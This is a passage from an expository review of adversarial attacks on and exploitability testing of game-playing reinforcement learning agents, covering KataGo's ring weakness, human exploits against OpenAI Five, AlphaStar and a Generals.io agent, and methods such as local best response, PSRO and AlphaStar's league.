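Each version would need a new adversary trained against it, because an attack designed for one agent can make a different agent look safe. Outside Go, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended agents and tested them against 432 attackers with different training settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another.

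### Could enough varied attacks close the gap?

Tseng and colleagues used far more compute to find attacks than to defend against them. Over the nine rounds, training adversaries took the equivalent of 5,114 days on one V100 GPU, about 18 times the 282 days it took to train KataGo to beat them. In the fourth round, the adversary took 1,195 days to train, while the defence that preceded it took 8.

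An attacker's costs look different when compared with the cost of training the victim from scratch:

| Adversary | V100-days added to its starting point | Total computing as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|
| Gift attack on KataGo, December 2023 | about 1,700 | 6% |
| Ring attack on KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | 13% |
| Large-ring attack on KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | 9% |
| Ninth adversary, against the nine-round defence | 1,005 | 26% |
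| Newcomer that attacks joints, against the nine-round defence | about 1,240 | 5% |
| Newcomer that passes, against the nine-round defence | 211 | 9% |
| Ring attack on the transformer | 409 | 467% |

The last row is so high because the transformer took only 563 days to train. The 26% compares the ninth adversary's total with the victim's, and both totals include the training days for the first eight adversaries. Someone who already had the eighth adversary would need only the extra 1,005 days, about 3.6% of the victim's total. For the large ring, the figure is 0.7%.

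Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers currently have the advantage, but their results also give some reason for optimism, because fixing any particular attack takes little compute and KataGo kept its old fixes while learning new ones. If researchers could produce varied attacks with much less compute, KataGo could train on far more of them and might eventually run out of weaknesses that an attacker has the compute to find. One proposal is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activity instead of searching for complete games that expose a mistake. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against populations of opponents and letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack, so that the adversary has no fixed target.

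The main objection is that there are an enormous number of possible rings, and an attacker needs only one that works. Training against nine attacks from the same family, including the original, did not protect KataGo from a tenth. Nobody has measured how much a network learns about other rings from each new one, so it is unclear whether 100 or 10,000 attacks would be enough. Variety probably matters more than the number of attacks, because an adversary that starts from the previous one tends to find a similar trick.

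### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has begun using transformer networks since these tests. Its developers announced the first official version with them on the KataGo training website on 29 July 2026, describing the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The main training run began switching its self-play to them on 25 August. The highest-rated network is now a transformer, although the developers said in September that training problems were probably still holding these networks back.

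Tseng and colleagues' results make it unlikely that switching to transformers alone removed the ring weakness. But their transformer was much weaker than the new networks and had not been trained on ring positions, which the new networks' training run began including in 2022. The website's update notes list no tests against adversaries, and its ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which would not reveal a weakness that all of them share. Training a new adversary against one of the new transformers would directly test whether the weakness remains.

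## What have human players found by trying unusual tactics?

The adversary that found the ring attack on KataGo trained for thousands of GPU-days against an opponent that never changed. People play far fewer games, and they may not get a rematch or even know they are facing a program, but they bring ideas that self-play may never produce. In three video games, people have tried such ideas against very strong agents under very different conditions.

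### OpenAI Five against the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Every player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five, which learned by self-play and used a copy of the same network for each hero, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) then let the public play it for four days to find out whether people could reliably beat it. The company already knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-on-one bot.

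Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. OpenAI Five's wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play started. People won 1.0% of the 4,117 games that were not abandoned.

One team had ten of the 42 human wins, and only three other teams won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reports that the ten wins were consecutive and that the team consistently used split-pushing. Players who split-push attack buildings in different parts of the map instead of meeting the other team in a large fight.

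Ten wins in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a team with an even chance in each game would manage it about once in 1,000 attempts. General skill is also a doubtful explanation, because the world champions had just lost both their games to OpenAI Five. The tactic's success fits Berner and colleagues' description of how the agent played. Early in training, it sought large group fights and fell far behind when opponents avoided them. It later learned to gather resources when behind, but still relied heavily on group battles. An agent that mostly plays copies of itself may get little practice against a team that refuses to fight. Nobody tested this explanation, for example by training the agent against split-pushing and arranging a rematch.

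Few other teams had much time to find such a tactic, because the average team played only 2.3 games. GamesBeat reports a 24% win rate for teams that won at least once. If that rate was calculated from their combined games, these 29 teams played about 175 games, or about six each. Playing more games may have helped them win, but stronger teams may also have been more willing to keep playing.

The rules also limited what people could try. The agent supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed items that let a player control several units at once. The choice of heroes can matter a great deal. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a strong human team, then lost the third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). But bad heroes handicap any player, so this loss is weak evidence that the agent struggled with unfamiliar tactics.

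OpenAI Five was far from optimal play. Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch with about 20% of the compute used for OpenAI Five, and it won over 98% of games against the final version. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the two sides of the map are about equal, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least about 0.96. That is close to the lower bound for KataGo at 4,096 visits. However, the new agent won because it was a better player in general, whereas KataGo's adversary played at a beginner's level and won by exploiting a blind spot.

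People could also join OpenAI Five as teammates. OpenAI was surprised by how well this worked, and testers said they felt supported by the bots. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself, and agents trained that way in Hanabi and Overcooked played poorly with unfamiliar partners. The reports from OpenAI and the testers are impressions, so they do not measure how much worse the team played with a person on it.

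### AlphaStar and the Cannon Rush

DeepMind's AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, and beat two of them, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the team drew agents from a trained population and never used the same one twice, so a weakness that a player noticed in one game might be absent from the next opponent.

MaNa then won a live exhibition game against a new prototype. StarCraft players who discussed the game pointed to an episode in which MaNa repeatedly flew a transport carrying a few units to the edge of the agent's base. The agent kept responding the same way, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger army. The prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the earlier population. It also had to move a camera around the map, while the earlier agents could see all visible units at once. MaNa clearly found a habit to exploit, but a single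 game cannot separate the effect of that habit from the effects of shorter training and a new interface.

Strong players used uncommon strategies, such as the much simpler Cannon Rush, to easily beat the version of AlphaStar that reached the top league later in 2019. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports these losses, based on the games that DeepMind had released.

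A Photon Cannon is a stationary gun that normally defends a player's own base. In a Cannon Rush, a player sends a worker across the map at the start of the game and secretly builds a power source and several cannons beside the opponent's base. Once finished, the cannons destroy buildings and workers before the opponent has much of an army. The plan is risky because it uses resources the attacker would otherwise spend on their economy. A defender who notices it early can send workers to destroy the unfinished buildings and will then be ahead.

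The defence therefore depends on scouting. Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they have to send a unit to look for hidden construction. Huang and colleagues observed that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. Even with very good control of its units in battle, it could discover the cannons too late to stop them.

An experiment supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues trained two versions of their own copy of AlphaStar for five days. One version also learned to predict the opponent's plans and was rewarded for scouting that improved those predictions. These additions raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against an opponent that always used the same plan, based on a unit called the Stalker, but by only 6 to 10 percentage points against three other fixed plans. The experiment did not measure their effect against the Cannon Rush.

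The Cannon Rush was unusual at this level of play, but DeepMind had reported that such rushes were popular early in the training of its first AlphaStar population and disappeared as training continued. This shows how a tactic can become rare in training because good opponents beat it, which leaves later agents less practice against it. It does not show that the 2019 version had learned the defence and forgotten it, because that version came from a new training run.

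AlphaStar's ranked games were a poor test of how often people could exploit this. Its final version played 30 games with each of the three races, under an anonymous account and against opponents chosen by the game's matchmaking system. Because those opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, they could not study it beforehand or choose a tactic to use against it. Vinyals and colleagues state that games under these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. Huang and colleagues do not count the Cannon Rushes or give AlphaStar's win rate against them, and strong human players lose to the tactic too. Still, MaNa said he could spot some of the system's weaknesses, according to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019).

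### Professionals who could study their opponent

Huang and colleagues gave people a much better chance against their own agent, ROA-Star, which they trained with an improved version of AlphaStar's method. Three leading professionals each played it 20 times, with ten games in one session and ten a week later, and had breaks in which they could watch replays and plan. The researchers encouraged them to try different ways of finding a weakness.

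Each player could choose a flat fee of 100 yuan per game, or 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss:

| Player | Payment | Games the agent won | Games the agent lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan | Flat fee | 12 | 8 |
| Jieshi | By result | 10 | 10 |
| MacSed | By result | 10 | 10 |

The agent was ahead of all three players early on, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it and tried more strategies. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could beat it continually, because it still won at least half its games against each of them. But that figure includes the early games, when the agent was ahead. It finished level with Jieshi and MacSed, so it must have lost more than half of its later games against them. If the players were still improving, 20 games may have been too few to show how well they could do against it.

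The agent did stop the same Cannon Rush when a professional tried it. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, then the second-ranked professional playing the same race, for a prize of $100 per match. The agent won the first match 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. The results changed in the same direction, but five games are far too few to show that herO had learned to beat the agent.

### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

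Generals.io is a browser game in which two players build up armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. As in StarCraft II, each player sees only the area around its own territory.

People beat an earlier Generals.io agent by defending and building a lasting advantage. The agent first imitated human players and then trained by self-play, which always led it to gather an army and attack very aggressively. This was enough to reach the top 100 players, according to Straka's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026). Straka calls the style a local optimum because attacking worked well enough for training to keep reinforcing it, and the agent explored too little to discover slower plans. With extra rewards for land, armies and castles, plus a small pool of past opponents, a later version reached the top 25 but still won only about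 10% of its games against the very best people.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained the next agent without either remedy. It learned from scratch by playing against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. A much faster simulator let it train on 260 billion time steps, compared with about 143 million samples for its predecessor. This suggests that more experience can overcome such a local optimum, although the researchers also changed the network and other parts of the training.

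One fixed version of the agent then played on the game's public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. The two highest-rated human players, Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, knew they were facing a bot and played it many times. The agent beat Mithraaaa 189–67 and shimatetsu 32–18, including a few later games.

There is no sign that players found a reliable counter. Of the 24 opponents who played at least ten rated games during the two months, none won more than 43%. Shimatetsu won 17 of 42 games in this period but only one of eight afterwards. The agent's lead in the standings was also larger in the last three weeks than in any earlier week. A counter that spread among players should have reduced that lead. The lead is an imperfect measure because the displayed rating also rises as the system becomes more certain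 of a player's strength.

Straka and colleagues do not analyse what the winners did in the agent's 201 losses. Some losses are unavoidable in a game with so much hidden information, but a few players may have had a tactic that worked unusually well.

They also don't report training an attacker or measuring exploitability in any other way. Other developers have since trained agents for the game. Straka writes that the agent had slipped to second on the ladder as people built on the released code, and Arnold (2026) describes a bot competition with 116 entrants in its first phase, which lasted a week. But unlike an attacker, which needs to beat only one opponent, a bot has to play well against everyone to win a tournament.

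A proper attack might take fairly little compute. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. The ring attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, and the same share here would be about 94 GPU-hours. This estimate is rough because the compute needed to find a weakness varies greatly, even within Go.

### Many opponents or many rematches

Suppose a tactic always beats an agent, but only one player in 1,000 would think of trying it. If AlphaStar's final version met a different opponent in each of its 90 ranked games, the chance that at least one of them would try it is about 9%. The chance is about 16% for the 173 accounts that played the Generals.io agent and 96% for the 3,193 teams that played OpenAI Five. Large public tests are therefore good at revealing rare ideas, but they may not give players enough games to develop an idea into a dependable tactic.

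Rematches help players test unusual tactics, and replays help them understand why something worked. A ranked ladder discourages experimenting because every failed attempt lowers the player's rating. Payment by result rewards winning but makes it costly to test an idea that may take ten losses to perfect. A flat fee removes that cost, but also the financial reason to keep looking for a win. A bonus for showing a tactic that wins, say, eight of ten games against a fixed agent would reward the search more directly.

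Even then, people might never consider some of the tactics that work. The ring attack begins with a group of stones that looks lost, and players skilled enough to use it well have normally learned to avoid such positions. The trained adversary had no habit of avoiding them, and once people had seen its plan, a person could use it without a computer.

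## How can one tell whether a policy is strong or only untested?

Human players can miss a weakness, and so can any test that relies on a fixed set of opponents. Suppose a policy faces ten opponents equally often, always beats nine of them and always loses to the tenth. Its average win rate is 90%, but its worst case is 0%. The average can also change while the policy stays the same. It rises to 99% if the tester adds 90 more opponents that the policy always beats, and it falls if other players copy the tenth opponent's tactic.

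Reward during self-play is even less informative. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent averages zero against an exact copy of itself, whether it plays perfectly or at random.

More games help only if they bring in new opponents. Suppose a policy plays 300 independent games against one fixed opponent and loses none. If its loss rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the policy loses less than about 1% of its games against that opponent, but has learned nothing about any other. If each game is against a random member of a large population, the 1% bound applies to the average loss rate across the population, so a rare tactic could still win every time.

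### What a rating leaves out

Elo gives each player a single number $r$ and predicts

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}}.$$

Elo gives each player a single number, which cannot represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even game for every pair. Elo can also be wrong when there is no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. If all three pairs play equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings predict 67%, 64% and 78%.

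Ratings also depend on which policies enter the tournament. If a tournament between rock, paper and scissors gains seven more copies of scissors, rock beats eight of its nine opponents while paper beats only one. Elo then ranks rock far above paper, although paper still beats rock every time.

Nash averaging, which scores agents against an equilibrium mixture of the available agents, ignores such copies but works only for two-player zero-sum games. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended this property to any number of players and any payoffs. Their method uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution $\sigma$ over everyone's strategies together. No player gains on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead of following the distribution. The rating of player $p$'s strategy $a'$ is the average change in payoff from such a commitment:

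$$r_p(a')=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a',a_{-p})-G_p(a)\big],$$

where $G_p$ is the player's payoff, $a$ is everyone's choice of strategy and $a_{-p}$ is the choice of the others. Many distributions satisfy the condition, so the algorithm picks one that makes the largest of these changes as low as possible, then the next largest, and so on. The best possible rating is 0, and rock, paper and scissors all get it, however many copies of scissors there are.

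But even this rating only summarises results among the agents entered. If nobody has yet found the strategy that beats the top agent, no formula can recover it from the results.

### Computing the worst case exactly

In a small game, a program can compute the best possible opponent instead of relying on the opponents a policy happens to meet. It holds the policy under test fixed and works backwards from the end of the game. Whenever the opponent has to act, the program considers all the hidden situations that fit what the opponent has seen. The opponent cannot tell these situations apart, so it has to take the same action in all of them. The program weights each situation by how likely the fixed policy is to have led there, then chooses the action with the highest weighted value. Doing this for both seats gives the policy's exact exploitability.

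Researchers did this calculation in 2011 for a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. It is infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about $10^{160}$, and for Go. Recent work therefore often combines exact and approximate tests. *NashPG* (2025), for example, reports exact exploitability for two very small poker games and for small versions of two board games with hidden moves. In larger games, it trains a new opponent against each saved policy and plays the policies against one another. The exact figures show whether a training method can approach equilibrium in small games, but not whether the policies it produces in large games are safe from exploitation.

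### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to test no-limit poker policies with little computation. Their program, local best response, can look up how the bot under test would play any hand. It starts by treating all the bot's possible pairs of private cards as equally likely. After each action by the bot, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the bot would take that action with those cards, then rescales the results to add up to one.

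The program then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead. It assumes that the bot may fold at once, but that otherwise neither player will bet again. Let $f$ be the probability that the bot folds, $w$ the program's chance of winning if it does not, $P$ the pot, $c$ the cost of matching the bot's last bet, and $b$ the size of the raise. The value of raising is

$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\big[w(P+b)-(1-w)(c+b)\big].$$

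The program compares this value for several bet sizes with the values of calling and folding. Its assumption about future betting is usually wrong, but it plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the bot's exploitability.

The top three bots in the 2016 computer poker championship finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed bots and two older ones against a program designed to exploit them, and found that each could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The third-placed bot lost less to the program than the second-placed bot, which had beaten it in the championship.

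The result depends heavily on how the program is set up. Against the second-placed bot, it won 763 thousandths per hand when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start. It won 3,763 thousandths per hand when it had to check or call during the first two of the four betting rounds. The restriction helped because the program is greedy and bets heavily as soon as it is ahead, instead of waiting for more information.

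One test completely failed to expose a poker bot's weakness. The bot distinguished every possible hand but considered only a few bet sizes. The testing program lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it used those same sizes, although a full best response using them would have won 90. It won 2,403 once it used bet sizes that the bot had not prepared for. Someone who had stopped after the first test might have concluded that the bot was very hard to beat.

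### Learning a best response

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaced the poker-specific assumptions with a learned network and a tree search. Before each move, the attacker samples possible hidden situations, weighted by their probability given the opponent's policy. It then searches ahead, using that policy to predict the opponent's moves and its own network to evaluate the positions it reaches. As in AlphaZero, the network learns from the search and from game results.

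The researchers first tested the attacker where they knew, or could reasonably assume, the right answer. Against opponents that moved at random, it won at least 90% of what a perfect attacker would. Against near-equilibrium policies in seven small games, it won 95% to 99.9%. It did less well in no-limit poker. There it won 1.259 big blinds per hand against a reconstruction of the bot that finished second in 2016, while another method, local best response, had won up to 4.02 per hand against the original bot by waiting for the later rounds.

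One of two Go agents trained in the style of AlphaZero learned to predict the final result from each position, while the other learned from value estimates 25 steps later. The first agent won only 23.25% of its games against the second, but looked less exploitable, since an attacker won about 20% of its games against the first and about 40% against the second.

A better training schedule changed these estimates. The attacker first trained against AlphaZero limited to one search simulation per move, and the limit then rose in stages to 800. Timbers and colleagues put the attacker's win rate at around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the same graph, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. Either way, the first attacker's low win rates were partly due to its poor training, so they are weak evidence about which agent is safer.

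The attacker's learning curve also helps, because it can show how hard a weakness is to find, which a single exploitability figure does not. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared a rough equilibrium policy with one that always folds. Their exploitabilities are almost the same, 1.01 and 1, but the first was much harder for the attacker to exploit.

### When an attack fails

Training an attacker against a policy gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is. If the attack fails, the policy may be strong, or the attacker may have had too little training, too small a network or a bad starting point.

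Researchers can make an attacker's failure more informative in several ways. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers with different methods and reports the best result, which it still describes as a lower bound. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a test suite for competitive Pokémon, starts the attacker from a policy that imitates existing play, because an attacker that starts from a random policy may never win. It trains a separate attacker for each team the agent can use, and recommends repeated attempts.

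*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and trains a separate attacker for each seat. The attackers' reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against Solly's later versions. This could mean that Solly had improved, or that its mistakes had become too subtle for the attackers' small networks to find. In the three-player game, each attacker played against two fixed copies of Solly, so the test did not cover two opponents working together.

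*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026), a study of simulated electricity markets, retrains one agent at a time while the others stay fixed. If the agents gain little, it treats the outcome as an approximate equilibrium. This is justified only if the retraining would have found a large gain where one existed. One way to check is to run the same retraining, with the same budget, against a comparable agent with a known weakness. If it misses that weakness, its failure to find one in another policy is weak evidence that the policy is strong.

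### Why report the attacker's compute?

With unlimited resources, an attacker could beat almost any agent by training a better player. This would show only that the agent is imperfect, which is already clear in a game as large as Go. Wang and colleagues therefore reported the compute used for training and search alongside win rates. They also checked that weaker players could beat the adversary.

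Tseng and colleagues define a victim's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. Repeating the victim's own training should produce an equal player that wins half the games, so for a 50% win rate this value can't exceed the compute used to train the victim. A successful attack that uses less compute lowers this upper limit, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit, because someone may find a more efficient method.

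Stating an attack's training compute as a percentage of the victim's can mislead if the victim's compute is uncertain. Wang and colleagues put the ring attack at 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng and colleagues put it at 10% because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more compute.

Another proposed test measures how quickly the victim's results against an adversary improve as its search increases. The baseline is how quickly a policy improves with more search against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the agent is poor at correcting that particular weakness by searching more.

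A third test is whether a competent person, taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer, could consistently and deliberately get a better result. KataGo fails this test because amateurs can easily stop the ring attack. The test separates mistakes that people would avoid from losses to a generally stronger player.

### Held-out partners and opponents

A worst-case opponent is often the wrong test for agents that have to cooperate, because a partner can always refuse to help. Swapping agents between training runs, as in joint-policy correlation, avoids this problem, but the unfamiliar agents all come from the same training method. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test suite with more varied unfamiliar agents.

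Melting Pot has 21 simulated worlds for two to 16 players, and about 85 test scenarios. Developers can train their agents in the worlds as much as they like, but the test scenarios add other agents that the developers' agents have not trained with. The test team gives the added agents particular habits by rewarding them for particular events. In one world, where players have to clean a river so that berries will grow, some of the added agents clean only if others do.

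In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority, and in others they are a minority that must adapt to the others. A third kind of scenario fills every place with copies of one agent, which reveals whether that agent depends on others to do part of the work. In an environment about chemical reactions, one method did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly with copies, because some of its agents had learned specialised roles.

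Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents with three learning methods, for a billion steps per agent. They also trained versions that shared rewards. In two of the coordination games, two of the reward-sharing versions scored about as well as the ordinary agents in training, but in the tests their scores were much closer to those of random play. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so uncooperative ones could exploit them. In the river-cleaning world, however, only agents that shared rewards did significantly better than random.

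"Exploiters", agents trained directly on a test scenario, were meant to set the top of the scoring scale. In two competitive worlds, they did not always get the highest score, although they had practised against the same opponents used in the test. Those opponents were too strong for the exploiters to learn from at first, whereas self-play had given the other agents opponents of their own level. This is direct evidence that an attacker can fail even when a better response exists.

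The suite measures how well agents cope with unfamiliar behaviour in a familiar world, and the results depend on which behaviours its designers included. A good average has the same limits as a good win rate, so the scores for individual scenarios matter too.

### Searching for situations that go wrong

Another approach is to search for starting positions that an agent handles badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) did this for TiZero, which had trained for 45 days and was the leading agent in an eleven-a-side football simulator. The method, MADRID, compares TiZero with 51 reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots.

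MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores one starting position for each combination of ball area and reference policy, or 8,160 in all. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and ball slightly at random, and plays short games from the result. If $\pi_T$ is TiZero, $\pi_R$ the reference policy and $V$ the average result, with 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, the position's score is

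$$V(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V(\pi_T,\pi_T).$$

The score is how much better the reference policy does against TiZero than TiZero does against itself from the same position. A new position replaces the stored one for its area if it scores higher. Even the best reference policy may not be optimal, so the score is a lower bound on how much TiZero could have improved.

In random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and the reference policies scored about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent could walk the ball past three defenders.

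These percentages don't show how often TiZero fails in ordinary matches, because MADRID searched for failures. Each score was also an average over only four repetitions, and keeping the highest of many such scores favours lucky results. The worst positions therefore need fresh games to confirm them. MADRID is most useful for finding specific mistakes that developers can study.

### Matching the measure to the question

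*VGC-Bench* separately measures how well an agent plays in matches, how well it copes with unfamiliar teams, and how much a trained attacker can win from it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) measures how well an agent exploits weak opponents by dividing the agent's winnings by what a best response would win from the same opponent. An agent that scores well on this measure can still be easy to exploit. The score is also mostly noise against a near-equilibrium opponent, because there is almost nothing to win.

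| Question | Suitable measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these agents does best against the others? | Results for every pair, with a rating that ignores copies | Results against anyone not included |
| How much can the best possible opponent win? | Exact exploitability | How the method does in games too large to calculate |
| Does the agent have a serious weakness? | A trained attacker | Whether a failed attack means the agent is safe |
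| How costly is the weakness to find? | Compute used by the cheapest successful attack | Whether a cheaper attack exists |
| Can the agent work with strangers? | Cross-play and held-out co-players | How it does with other kinds of stranger |
| Where does it make mistakes? | Automated search for bad positions | How often those positions arise in real games |
| How well does it punish weak play? | Winnings as a share of the best response's | How exploitable the agent is itself |

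## Do populations of opponents and equilibrium-seeking methods remove the weaknesses?

Exploitability tests and trained attackers find weaknesses after training, while other methods try to prevent them during training. Some train each new policy against a population of earlier ones, and others change the learning rule so that policies settle near an equilibrium instead of cycling. Several of these methods provably reduce exploitability to zero in two-player zero-sum games. But the population methods need a best response at every round, and nobody can compute one exactly in a large game.

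### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. To play the average, an agent picks one stored policy at random before each game and uses it until the end.

Suppose the first policy in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. The best response is paper, so the second policy plays paper. Paper is also the best response to an even mixture of rock and paper, so the third policy plays it too. The average is now one third rock and two thirds paper, and paper and scissors do equally well against it. If ties go to the move that was not played last, scissors comes next. Under this rule, the counts of the three moves never differ by more than two, and the exploitability of the average after $t$ policies is exactly $1/t$. If ties go to the move that was played last, exploitability falls more slowly.

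Ordinary self-play would stay at an exploitability of 1, so this is a large improvement. However, making the average ten times less exploitable takes ten times as many policies. In rock-paper-scissors, each best response can be read from the payoff table, but in a large game, finding each one is a complete reinforcement learning problem.

### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, the method that Lanctot and colleagues used to make laser-tag agents less dependent on their training partners, choose the mixture of old policies more carefully. The algorithm starts with one policy per player, usually a random one, and repeats four steps:

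1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player only chooses which stored policy to use, and compute a mixture for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the others' mixtures.
4. Add the new policies to the population.

With exact best responses and equilibrium mixtures, a population that contains only rock develops like this:

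| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

Adding the second policy does not reduce exploitability, because paper beats rock and the mixture therefore drops rock. Exploitability then falls to zero in a single step. If the game also includes water, a move that draws with every other move, the algorithm stops at the same point without finding water.

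Lanctot and colleagues point out that rock-paper-scissors is a worst case because the algorithm needs every strategy in the game, which would be infeasible in Go. They cite evidence that many games need far fewer strategies, but nobody knows how many a game as large as Go would need.

Other mixtures turn the same procedure into older algorithms. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the best-response process that cycles, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle algorithm from 2003. Lanctot and colleagues worried that equilibrium weights would leave a new policy untrained in situations that the equilibrium mixture never reaches, so they gave every stored policy at least a small chance of selection.

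The guarantee depends on step 3. An exact best response to KataGo would be at least as damaging as the ring attack, but a learned one may not be, since the original ring adversary plateaued for a long time before it found a strategy that worked against deep search. If training had stopped before then, the algorithm would have found no profitable response and stopped adding to the population.

The amount of computation required makes it tempting to stop early. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the results table has $K^n$ entries. Ten policies per player gives 100 entries for two players and a million for six. Every player also needs its own training run in every round.

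In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) reduce the number of training games by collecting one set of games under the current mixtures and computing every player's response from it. However, those games may not contain the moves that a true best response would use. In Leduc poker, a small poker game, adding some deliberate exploration to the shared games brought the results close to those of the full method with far fewer training games. Alternating between shared and separate training brought them closer still. Random exploration would be much less likely to find a winning reply as unusual as the ring attack.

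### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues used a population on a far larger scale to train AlphaStar. They trained twelve agents at once for 44 days: three main agents (one for each of StarCraft II's races), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. They regularly added a frozen copy of each agent to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

The main agents were the ones meant for use after training. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against stored players. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. Among the stored players, the chance that agent $A$ would meet opponent $B$ was proportional to

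$$\big(1-P[A\text{ beats }B]\big)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose a main agent wins 90% of its games against 899 stored players and loses 90% against a single exploiter. Fictitious play would give that exploiter about 0.1% of the games, so the agent could almost ignore it. With $p=2$, the share is about 8%.

Main exploiters trained against the main agents, starting with older versions if the current ones were too strong. Once an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of training time, the league stored a copy and restarted the exploiter from a policy that imitated human players. League exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the league. Like KataGo's adversary, neither kind of exploiter had to play well in general.

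An exploiter can also revive a strategy that the other agents abandoned before learning to use it well, a pattern DeepMind (2019) calls a vicious cycle.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a simplified version with one map and one race:

| League | Rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
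| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The rating difference between the first and last rows corresponds to winning about three quarters of games. Relative population performance measures the result when two leagues play each other, each using an equilibrium mixture of its own players. It therefore shows how exploitable a league is by the other league's players, but not by an opponent outside both leagues.

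The rating test also somewhat favoured leagues with exploiters, because its opponents included the first 20 league exploiters from the full training run. Agents that had practised against similar exploiters were better prepared for them.

A second comparison left out the exploiters and varied how the main agents' opponents were chosen:

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
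|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Playing against the current version gave fast progress, and playing against past versions prevented forgetting. Combining the two kept both advantages. The last two rows differ by 21 points, so the ratings alone give almost no reason to store old opponents.

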